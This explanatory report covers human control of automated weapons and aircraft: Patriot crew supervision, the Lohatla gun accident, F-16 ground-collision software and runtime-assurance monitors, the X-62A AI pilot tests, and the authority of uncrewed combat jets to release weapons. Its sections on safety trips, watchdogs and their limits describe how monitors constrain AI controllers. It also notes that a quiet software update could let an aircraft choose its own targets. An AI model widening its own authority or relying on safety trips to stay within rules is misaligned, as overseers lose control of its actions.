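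Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He complains that officials have treated "a warm body" at the console as enough to meet the requirement for human control. This is a serious problem for Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised defensive weapons, which relies on an operator's ability to step in.

His remedy is expertise that goes beyond knowing the steps of a drill. In Armed Forces Journal, he proposes repeated practice on difficult cases under expert instructors, with soldiers staying in their jobs long enough to become good at them. Crews would learn how the computer classifies tracks, where it tends to fail and how to question its results. He estimates that even basic professional competence takes several years, and the Army's habit of moving soldiers between posts makes that hard to achieve. He also wants developers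 to test the weapon and its crew as one system, so that a confusing control counts as a fault in the weapon.

Hawley's team demonstrated this kind of training with an operational Patriot unit and reported good results. The Army bought more training equipment, added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not reorganise its courses around the method. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

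*Machine Failing* objects that experienced crews could not have done much in 2003 because they had too little time and poor identification data. This is persuasive for the Tornado, but crews did hold fire on and after 2 April, which suggests that distrust and a few extra seconds could make a difference. Hawley doubts that any amount of training can make people reliable supervisors of such a machine. Training should therefore be combined with limits that work even when the operator misses an error, such as narrower target criteria or a control like Weapon Safe.

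### The Lohatla gun

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured others during a live-fire exercise at the army's Lohatla training ground. The gun was an Oerlikon GDF, a Swiss-designed, twin-barrelled 35-millimetre weapon that can aim under computer control. The barrels swung away from the target area and fired towards the soldiers.

Early press reports suggested that a software fault might have caused the Lohatla accident, which became widely known as a case of a robot cannon firing on its own side. The South African military's inquiry later blamed an undetected mechanical failure, reportedly a small broken pin. Accounts differ on how much of the gun's automation was in use, and there is no good public evidence that a computer selected the soldiers as targets. The accident is therefore weak evidence about automated targeting, but a clear example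 of a powered weapon that people could not stop.

Press reports described an officer who was hit while trying to reach the gun to shut it down. Whether anyone else could have stopped it depends on how long it fired, and the accounts conflict on that too. Some describe a burst of 15 to 20 rounds, while others say the gun emptied its magazines of about 500. At a nominal 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, the short burst would have lasted about a second, too little time for anyone to react. Emptying the magazines would have taken almost half a minute. Someone with a remote cut-off might have stopped the gun in that time, but anyone running towards it would have had to cross its line of fire. Solid blocks that kept the barrels from turning towards the soldiers would have been a better safeguard, if they were strong enough to hold when the mechanism failed.

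## Automatic ground collision avoidance: software allowed to overrule the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that can take control of an F-16 fighter for a few seconds to stop it from flying into the ground. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. The software supervises the pilot, whereas Patriot crews had to supervise a machine and catch its rare mistakes.

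In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet (about 5,200 metres) to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. On the instructor's third call, the collision avoidance software rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

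### How the system decides

The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain how the computer compares this path with the ground. It reads a fan-shaped patch of a digital terrain map ahead of the aircraft, skewing the fan into any turn. It divides the patch into strips and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the terrain. If the predicted path touches that profile anywhere, the computer starts the recovery.

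Because the computer tests the recovery path and not the current one, it can wait until almost the last moment to take control. A pilot can dive straight at a target without the software intervening, as long as a pull-up would still clear the ground. Once the aircraft is pointing safely above the terrain, the software gives control back.

The F-16 uses the same manoeuvre every time, which works because fighters climb well. A heavy transport may be unable to climb over a ridge. For such aircraft, Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested software that predicts three or five escape paths, including turns. It waits until every path would hit terrain, then flies the one with the most time left before impact, with a safety margin.

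### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers worked from three rules, in this order:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If the third rule conflicts with either of the others, the system stays inactive. For example, it does nothing if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because pulling up while upside down would fly the aircraft into the ground.

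The purpose of the system comes last because earlier systems had failed by interfering too much. The F-16 already had several ground warnings, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to ignore false warnings or switched the systems off. A programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite all the added systems.

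Real emergencies are so rare that, as with Patriot, even a small error rate could make most activations false. Many pilots would then turn the system off before it could save them.

A needless recovery can also be dangerous, especially in close formation. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an Aviation Week reporter's account of the 1998 test flights, describes a demonstration in which the manoeuvre threw a stowed data cartridge through its cover and into the canopy. The test director expected pilots to hit their heads on it too.

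A version for light aircraft shows why testers need to measure needless activations separately from protection. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), Hook, Urban and colleagues ran it through more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and it protected the aircraft in 98.5 percent of them. They then applied it to recordings of more than 8,000 real flights and found that it would have activated needlessly in over 30 percent of them, mostly around airports.

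### From research aircraft to the fleet

The first version, in the mid-1980s, protected a research F-16 during tests of an automated attack system. It used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992, engineers replaced the altimeter with a digital terrain map.

The United States and Sweden then developed the system together. In 1998 their team made 29 test flights with more than 350 manoeuvres, but fitting the necessary hardware to ordinary F-16s would have cost too much. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, poor accident data also held the programme back. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the earlier analysis in 2003 and found that it counted accidents but not flying hours. With those hours added, he could show that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from neither combat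 nor mechanical faults. Fabara (2012) reports that 34 F-16s flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people.

By then the Air Force had upgraded its F-16s for other reasons, so the system no longer needed new hardware. A final research programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the trials were independent and typical of real emergencies, the calculation used earlier for the Sergeant York shows that this record is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.18 percent, or one in 560. That is strong evidence for a system that acts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash. Engineers still made changes before fielding to widen protection and reduce needless activations, and another round of test flights began in autumn 2011.

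The F-35 received the system in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler carrier jets.

### Saves, failures and trust

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these figures when she announced that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The figures may be several years old, because they also appear in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a web page that describes the 2019 fielding on the F-35 as a future plan. The system has already exceeded the Air Force's earlier forecast that it would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service.

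Counting an event as a save requires a judgment about what would have happened without the system. In two cases the pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but according to Futurism, the Air Force Safety Center told PopSci that they would have been too late without it. This judgment is fairly easy to make from flight data. The number of crashes per flying hour would be a better measure of the system as a whole, because it also includes the accidents the system failed to prevent.

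There is much less public information about failures. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of the software, claims that no F-16 has flown into the ground since the system was installed. That is hard to confirm without knowing which crashed aircraft had a working system. The system has known gaps. The 1998 version switched to standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear or opened the refuelling door, and some older terrain maps contained errors of hundreds of feet. In 2016, two years after fielding began, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reported that a test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

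Pilots appear to have trusted the system because it rarely interfered with their flying and they had heard about crashes it prevented. Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for a field study published in 2017 and found that most accepted and trusted the system, while keeping a healthy scepticism. They also found that a display cue warning of an approaching automatic recovery might change how pilots flew. A pilot who uses the cue to judge how low to fly is relying on an emergency backup for routine flying, which leaves less protection when something goes wrong.

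### The pilot's override

Pilots initially insisted on final authority, so the team behind the 1998 tests let them override the automatic recovery at any time. The team changed its mind after flights over mountains, where overriding the autopilot for just 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft drop hundreds of feet, and even a slight push in the wrong direction could take it below its minimum altitude.

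The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits, and could cancel the recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. This was better because it kept a confused pilot from spoiling the recovery by accident but let a pilot who knew the recovery was a mistake stop it with one deliberate action. The fielded system also has an override. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm.

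### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance, which pairs a complex controller with a simple monitor. In the F-16, the controller is the human pilot, but it could also be a neural network that nobody can fully test. The monitor checks the controller's commands and lets them through while they are safe. Otherwise it switches to a backup controller, such as one that performs the roll and pull-up.

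The monitor can't simply check whether the limit has been broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. They call a state safe only if the system can stay within its limits from then on. For a monitor with a fixed backup, this gives a simple switching rule:

- Predict where the system will be if the controller's command runs for one more step.
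- If the backup could still keep the system within its limits from there, allow the command.
- If not, switch to the backup now.

A system that starts in a safe state stays safe whatever the controller does, because either the next state is also safe or the backup takes over while it can still succeed. This guarantee depends on how accurate the prediction model is and on whether the backup works.

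Engineers can therefore update the complex controller without verifying the monitor again, which partly solves the problem of testing software that changes every week. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with runtime assurance. A drone whose autopilot keeps heading for the ground might never crash, but it would spend its flight climbing away instead of carrying out its mission.

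Some monitors avoid an abrupt switch by changing each unsafe command as little as possible. Those that do switch also need a rule for giving control back. If they return control when the system is only just safe, the controller may immediately cause another emergency.

### A worked example

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots). It is 1,000 metres up and losing 125 metres of height every second, so it will hit the ground in 8 seconds. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes constant speed. The height needed for a recovery is roughly:

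*h* = *V* sin *γ* × *t* + *V*²(1 − cos *γ*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)*g*) + *b*

Here *V* is the speed, *γ* is the dive angle, and *t* is the time needed to roll level and build up the pull. *n* is the strength of the pull-up as a multiple of gravity, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, and *b* is a buffer for errors.

| Part of the recovery | Height needed |
|---|---|
| Rolling level and building up the pull, 1.2 seconds | 150 metres |
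| Pull-up at 5 g | 213 metres |
| Buffer | 50 metres |
| Total | 413 metres |

The software should take over when the aircraft reaches 413 metres, which is (1,000 − 413) ÷ 125 = 4.7 seconds from now. Without the buffer, the last possible moment would be 5.1 seconds from now.

According to the 1998 account, pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground. This presumably means 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible, since no aircraft could recover from a steep dive that late. On that reading, an alert pilot in the example would act after 3.6 seconds, and the software would do nothing. If the software took over any earlier, it would interfere with normal flying.

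A map error can use up this narrow margin. If the ground is 100 metres higher than the map shows, the recovery must start within 4.3 seconds, and the software acts 0.4 seconds too late. A 150-metre buffer would save the aircraft, but a 200-metre buffer would trigger the recovery before most pilots would pull up. An accurate map therefore helps prevent needless activations as well as crashes.

### Watchdogs on test ranges

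Testers use the same method to fly experimental autonomy before they trust it. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, they have used TACE, watchdog software from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It runs between the experimental software and the aircraft's autopilot. If the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area or break another safety limit, TACE cuts off the experimental software and sends the aircraft to a safe location. It can also feed the experimental software simulated aircraft and threats, so testers can try risky encounters without other aircraft nearby.

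A watchdog has to act while the aircraft still has room to turn before the boundary. It should also have its own source of position data. Otherwise one navigation error could mislead both the autonomy and the watchdog, much as similar radars misled several Patriot batteries at once. Crewed test aircraft also have a safety pilot.

The 1998 team also used an imaginary floor, set at 6,000 feet for a steep dive that simulated an unconscious pilot, so a late recovery would have broken a test limit instead of destroying the aircraft. They abandoned the first attempt when the airspeed exceeded the test limit. On the second, the aircraft levelled out 280 feet above the floor. For easier low-level flights, they lowered the floor to 50 feet. Engineers on the ground watched the speed and angles and could call off a run, and the pilots could order an immediate pull-up by squeezing the gun trigger. An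 imaginary floor is a good way to widen the software's authority because testers can reduce the margin in steps while the software performs the same task.

### Dangers that a monitor can't measure

This approach requires a danger that engineers can define and measure in advance. The ground is an unusually good case because it stays still, maps show its height, and climbing is nearly always safe. The light-aircraft version had problems around airports because a normal landing also takes an aircraft towards the ground. Height and speed were not always enough to distinguish a landing from a crash, because the difference depended partly on what the pilot intended.

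Target choice is much harder to monitor than altitude, which can be measured directly. A monitor can stop a weapon from firing outside a set area, but to tell a rocket launcher from a civilian lorry it has to classify the vehicle, and it may make the same mistake as the weapon. A monitor using the same false radar track as the Patriot that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 could have approved the launch. There may also be no safe fallback, because holding fire protects a friendly jet but leaves troops exposed if the target is a real missile.

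A monitor could check that a plan of attack gives aircraft enough fuel and keeps them out of closed airspace. But engineers have no comparable way to measure whether the plan relies on a wrong guess about where the enemy is, or to calculate the last moment at which a commander could still recover from that mistake.

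## AI pilots: from the X-62A test aircraft to uncrewed combat aircraft

Between 2020 and 2026, AI pilots went from a simulator contest to flying a modified F-16, and the US Air Force then ordered two types of uncrewed jet that will carry similar software. The software gained authority over a real aircraft's flight, but not over its weapons. Although it decided for itself when to shoot in the simulator, a person has to approve every weapon release on the new jets.

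### The AlphaDogfight contest

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop autonomy that fighter pilots could trust. It started with dogfighting, in which pilots fight close enough to see each other's aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by a team of finalists, explains that human pilots have to master dogfighting before they learn to escort other aircraft or attack air defences.

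In the AlphaDogfight contest, each team's program flew a simulated F-16 against one opponent at a time. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory hosted trials in October 2019 and January 2020 and streamed the finals online in August 2020 (DARPA, 2020). In practice rounds, the finalists also faced expert human pilots and DARPA's own programs, some of which flew like cruise missiles. This variety was useful because a program trained against a single opponent may learn only how to beat that one.

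The finalists who wrote the paper used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Their method, soft actor-critic, searches for the way of flying with the highest expected value of this sum over all time steps *t*:

Σ *γ*^*t* × (*r* + *αH*)

Here *r* is the reward at that step, for instance for getting behind the opponent. The factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. *H* measures how varied the program's choices are, and *α* sets how strongly that variety is rewarded, which keeps the program from settling on the first tactic that works. The team trained several policies for different parts of a fight, plus a higher-level policy that picked among them during the fight.

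This formula accounts for safety only if the designers build it into the reward. If a near-collision doesn't lower the reward in simulation, the program isn't trained to avoid one.

Heron Systems, a small company, won with a program that attacked very aggressively. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses in its fights against other programs. The program then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres, but lost all five fights without firing a shot.

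Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) points out that the software received perfect data on the state of the fight, which the organisers could reproduce only in part for Banger. This gave the software a large advantage, because a human pilot has to find the other aircraft, keep it in sight through hard turns and judge its speed by eye.

DARPA officials said during the broadcast that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). They were right, because although the AI's 5–0 win in the simulation was a good reason to try such software in a real cockpit, it gave almost no evidence of how the software would cope with poor information or the physical risks of flying near another jet.

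### A simulator inside an F-16

The next stage used the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base. Engineers can program it to handle like many other aircraft. In TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the jet, described a "sandbox" in its flight controls where an AI program sends commands as if to a simulated aircraft.

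DARPA skipped a planned intermediate phase with smaller aircraft, which saved at least a year, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Unlike a small drone, the X-62A carries a crew, whose safety depended on the sandbox and on a safety pilot who could take control. In return, the developers got data from a full-size fighter and did not have to work out whether results from a model aircraft would carry over.

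The first AI flights took place over several days in early December 2022. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Johns Hopkins laboratory and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, each loaded their own programs. The programs flew from varied starting positions against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said the team had no major problems but found "some differences" from the simulation results. DARPA's announcement did not describe them. He considered them normal for a first move from virtual to live flight, and they probably were. But because these programs had learned to fly in simulation, they could have learned the wrong behaviour wherever the simulator was inaccurate.

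### Checking software that changes almost daily

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A made 21 test flights for the programme, in three periods. Over those flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software (DefenseScoop, 2024), an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight.

Engineers reprogrammed the AI almost every day. They could retrain a program in simulation and load the new version into the jet for its next flight. The school's director of research told Breaking Defense that the X-62A could fly twice a day, so a developer could quickly learn whether a change had worked.

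The main difficulty was deciding whether a new version of the software was safe to load. Daniela Rus, a computer scientist at MIT, contrasts learned software with older autonomous systems, for which experts write "if-then" rules that other experts can inspect. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said that learned software was "not fully understandable" and that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify it for flight-critical systems.

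The team therefore limited what the software could do instead of trying to prove that it would always work correctly. It used "safety trips", a form of the runtime assurance that keeps F-16 pilots from hitting the ground. These trips restricted how the aircraft could fly and when it could use its simulated weapons, and helped it avoid the ground and other aircraft.

That protection depends on how well the trips work. The published total of 100,000 changed lines does not separate changes to the AI from changes to the code around it. If most were in the AI, the trips could have stayed much the same, and each flight would have added to their test record. Earlier flights would be weaker evidence if engineers often rewrote the trips too.

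The AI also had to obey the training rules that human pilots follow in mock combat, which set out safety and ethical norms. Officials reported no violations during the campaign. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate as high as 13 percent, by the calculation used earlier for the Sergeant York.

The record would also count a flight as free of violations if a safety trip turned the aircraft away just before the AI broke a rule. The number of times the trips activated would therefore be a better measure of whether the AI had learned the rules. A fall in that number over the 21 flights would be good evidence for widening the AI's authority, while a steady number would mean that the AI still relied on the trips to stay within the rules.

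### The dogfights of September 2023

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a safety pilot would have had to notice a wrong turn, decide to intervene and move the controls. The order of the manoeuvres was therefore itself an important safeguard, because the team could watch the AI in slower, more predictable situations before it tried one where a person might be unable to help.

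According to the U.S. Air Force, safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. This record is encouraging, but it covers only the most closely prepared flights of the campaign.

Hefron and Valpiani told reporters in April 2024 that the AI had fought several engagements against standard F-16s, but they would not say who won because the results were classified, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ that his own company's fighter software won 99.9 percent of its engagements, but he did not say how many of those took place in real aircraft.

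The test pilots cared less about winning than the public did. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the goal was to find a safe way to test machine-learned software in the air, and that anyone who saw only a machine that could dogfight had missed the point. The campaign did well on that narrower goal.

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A while its AI fought a crewed F-16 (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Associated Press). Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. The flight showed that the Air Force's civilian leader had confidence in the team, but it was one more flight in a well-controlled setting and added little to the technical evidence.

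### Trust, sensors and uncooperative enemies

DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would leave the dogfight to the software while they managed the wider battle. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in L-29 training jets while cockpit sensors recorded their physical reactions, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School ran a further simulator trial and planned follow-up flights in the X-62A.

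These experiments are useful if researchers compare trust with performance, since the Patriot crews of 2003 had trusted their system too much.

The X-62A trials differed most from real combat in the information available to the AI. An Air Force test pilot wrote in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the jet did not use real-world sensors and had not faced contested conditions, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air combat. The AI presumably learned the other jet's position from a data link, with the other crew's cooperation. If so, the AI was flying a real aircraft but still receiving much of the same unrealistic information as in the AlphaDogfight simulations.

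An enemy will not transmit its position, so the AI would have to work with radar or infrared sensors that lose targets, confuse one aircraft with another and are vulnerable to jamming. Software trained on perfect data may treat a false detection as real and fly towards it.

The Air Force and DARPA planned to fill this gap with two programmes. DARPA's AI Reinforcements is meant to study fights between several aircraft in which the software has information about only part of the situation and conditions drift from those it was trained on. The Air Force's VENOM programme uses F-16s in their ordinary operational configuration as test aircraft. The Air Force planned to convert six, and the first had arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida by April 2024.

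VENOM is a sensible intermediate stage because the X-62A is unlike any other F-16. Its special flight controls could hide a fault that would appear on an ordinary jet. With VENOM's six aircraft, testers can also try software that has to coordinate with other aircraft.

*YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) links to a report of a later X-62A test in which the jet carried an infrared search pod and its AI intercepted a T-38 trainer acting as the enemy.

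### Two uncrewed jets

The Air Force's main use for this work is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that will fly with crewed fighters and take directions from a pilot. Kendall named the X-62A trials as one of several efforts that contributed to it. The first CCAs will mostly carry missiles for air combat and extend the range at which crewed fighters can detect the enemy.

In 2024 the Air Force funded two companies, Anduril and General Atomics, to build and test aircraft close to a production design. Companies that were not chosen stayed in a pool of more than 20 that could compete for later work, according to the Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*. This made it easier for the Air Force to drop a supplier later.

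General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025, according to the date on an official photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *From concept to flight*. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew that October (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). The Air Force named the two aircraft Vengeance and Fury in September 2026 (Stassis, *Vengeance and Fury*, 2026).

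Each aircraft has two layers of software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the flight software, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. The mission software, or "AI pilot", takes basic directions from a human operator, works out specific manoeuvres and passes commands to the flight software.

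The layers communicate through a government-owned standard, so the U.S. Air Force can move one company's mission software to another company's aircraft. The Air Force announced in February 2026 that it had validated this approach.

This arrangement makes rollback easier. If an AI pilot behaves badly, the Air Force could reinstall an older version or switch to a competitor's without changing the code that keeps the aircraft in the air. But it also requires more testing. Two aircraft and six approved software suppliers make 12 possible pairings, even before any updates. A standard connection ensures that commands arrive in the right form, but a turn that suits one aircraft may be a poor choice for the other.

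### The April 2026 crash

The flight software caused the programme's first publicly known crash. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

A safety review found that the YFQ-42's autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president, David Alexander, traced the fault to a new high-performance autopilot that engineers had developed for this prototype.

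The crash shows a limit of the layered design. Restrictions on the AI pilot would not have prevented it, because they work only if the flight software carries out safe commands correctly. Much of the debate about uncrewed fighters concerns the learned software, but a new autopilot also needs a long track record before anyone treats it as the dependable part of the system.

The Air Force stopped flights of the YFQ-42A for just over six weeks, while ground testing continued. General Atomics changed the software and reviewed the accident with the Air Force before technical authorities endorsed a return to flight, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Flights resumed by 21 May.

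The YFQ-44A kept flying. It comes from a different manufacturer, so there was little reason to expect the same autopilot fault. During the pause, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, who were neither engineers nor test pilots, flew it from Edwards on several sorties to work out how a unit would deploy and maintain such aircraft in a war.

It is wise to involve ordinary users before a design is final because they often notice problems that specialists have learned to work around. But the exercise focused on procedures and logistics and was not an independent operational test.

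Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response to the crash justified a decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He has a good case, because losing an empty aircraft over a desert is much better than discovering the same fault in combat beside a crewed fighter. Testers can also take risks with uncrewed aircraft that would be irresponsible with a pilot aboard.

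However, risky tests reduce later danger only if a bad result can delay or change officials' next decision. In this case, the next major decision came less than four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight.

### Production before the first missile shot

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, four months ahead of schedule and before either had fired a missile. In *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the Air Force said that they met "rigorous mission requirements" and were ready for full-scale manufacturing.

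The order of events resembles that of the Sergeant York, but the Air Force has more options for changing course than the Army had. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the contracts cover the first three production lots and that the Air Force will decide how many aircraft to buy from each company partly by how well it delivers "capability at speed and scale". If one design falls short, the Air Force can buy the other instead.

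Those criteria favour a company that delivers early, which could discourage it from pausing to investigate a minor fault. The Air Force could correct this by also basing orders on how openly and quickly a company reports problems.

In June the Air Force planned to buy more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by the end of the decade. By September its goal had grown to at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). Each aircraft costs roughly $30 million or less, about a third as much as an F-35, but the exact price is classified.

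The Air Force is buying the mission software separately from the aircraft and had not chosen a primary supplier when it ordered the aircraft. It put six companies in a six-year pool and funded three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, for the first of two six-month competitive phases. It plans to choose the primary supplier by summer 2027.

A supplier receives the full licence fee only if its software provides a useful combat capability that matches operators' feedback. This gives users more influence than they have in most weapons programmes. The fee would encourage safety more strongly if the Air Force also reduced it when an AI pilot exceeded its permitted area or relied too often on a safety trip. Otherwise, human pilots may reward the software that feels most capable, much as spectators admired Heron's aggression in 2020.

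### Who decides to fire

The weapons tests also proceeded in stages. Early in 2026 the YFQ-44A carried an inert missile so engineers could check how the aircraft handled. They then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon in a simulated environment to verify that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely.

In July the YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes an Anduril executive as saying that the company's software received a target's track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired.

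Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A took its own first shot at a digital target in late November. It launched the missile from an internal weapons bay, which the YFQ-44A doesn't have. Both tests progressed from inert carriage to live fire. The tests also matter for this aircraft because releasing a missile suddenly changes an aircraft's weight and balance, which the YFQ-42A's autopilot had miscalculated in April.

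Testers can use a digital target to safely test the release of a missile and the chain of commands before it, but this provides little evidence of whether the aircraft could identify a real enemy. If the track is wrong, as it was for the Patriot crews who shot down an F/A-18, an operator may approve an attack on a friendly aircraft, and the software will carry it out as commanded.

The Air Force has been firm about who decides. In U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, it stated that the aircraft will not use weapons autonomously, and that the decision to release any weapon belongs exclusively to a human operator who keeps command of the aircraft at all times. The present division of authority is roughly this:

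| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| How to keep the aircraft stable and on course | Flight software |
| Which manoeuvres to fly | Mission software, on basic directions from an operator |
| Whether to engage a target | Human operator |
| Whether to release a weapon | Human operator |
| How to carry out the steps of an approved attack | Aircraft, within limits that the pilot sets |

The last row leaves the most room for change. General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said in the same statement that the aircraft can carry out the "weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". In the July test this meant one operator, one track and one missile. But the parameters could also be an area, a time limit and a type of aircraft, and the software would then choose which aircraft to attack.

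As long as only an operator can select targets, the aircraft is exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09. A software update that let the aircraft choose among all the fighters in an area would make it an autonomous weapon without visibly changing it. The Air Force has six suppliers competing to improve this software, so it needs someone to check each update for that change in authority as well as for faults.

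Keeping the decision with a person will also get harder as operators take on more work. An F-22 pilot has already controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit. A pilot who is also flying a fighter and watching for threats might spend only one or two seconds on an approval that an operator on the ground would consider for 20. Tests with busy pilots, false tracks and several drones at once would show whether pilots really consider each request before approving it.

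### Australia's MQ-28

Australia carried out a more realistic weapons test earlier, in December 2025. Its air force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet in the same class as the American aircraft, and shot down a jet-powered target drone. The MQ-28 worked with an E-7A radar aircraft and a crewed F/A-18F fighter. Earlier that month, Turkey had fired at a real target drone from its Kizilelma.

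The Australian shot was better evidence that the whole chain works, because the missile had to find and hit a real flying target. It was still a single engagement against a target drone in a planned demonstration.

Aviation News' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Marks Breakthrough With First Autonomous Air-to-Air Engagement* (2025) calls the Australian mission "fully autonomous", while the US Air Force calls its own aircraft semi-autonomous. These labels are a poor guide to how much authority each machine had. An aircraft can fly an entire attack by itself after a person has approved the target, and a company selling it has an incentive to emphasise the flying. Comparing the two programmes would require knowing who selected the target, who approved the shot and how late that person could have cancelled it.

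## Uncrewed aircraft and boats that stopped responding, 2009 to 2025

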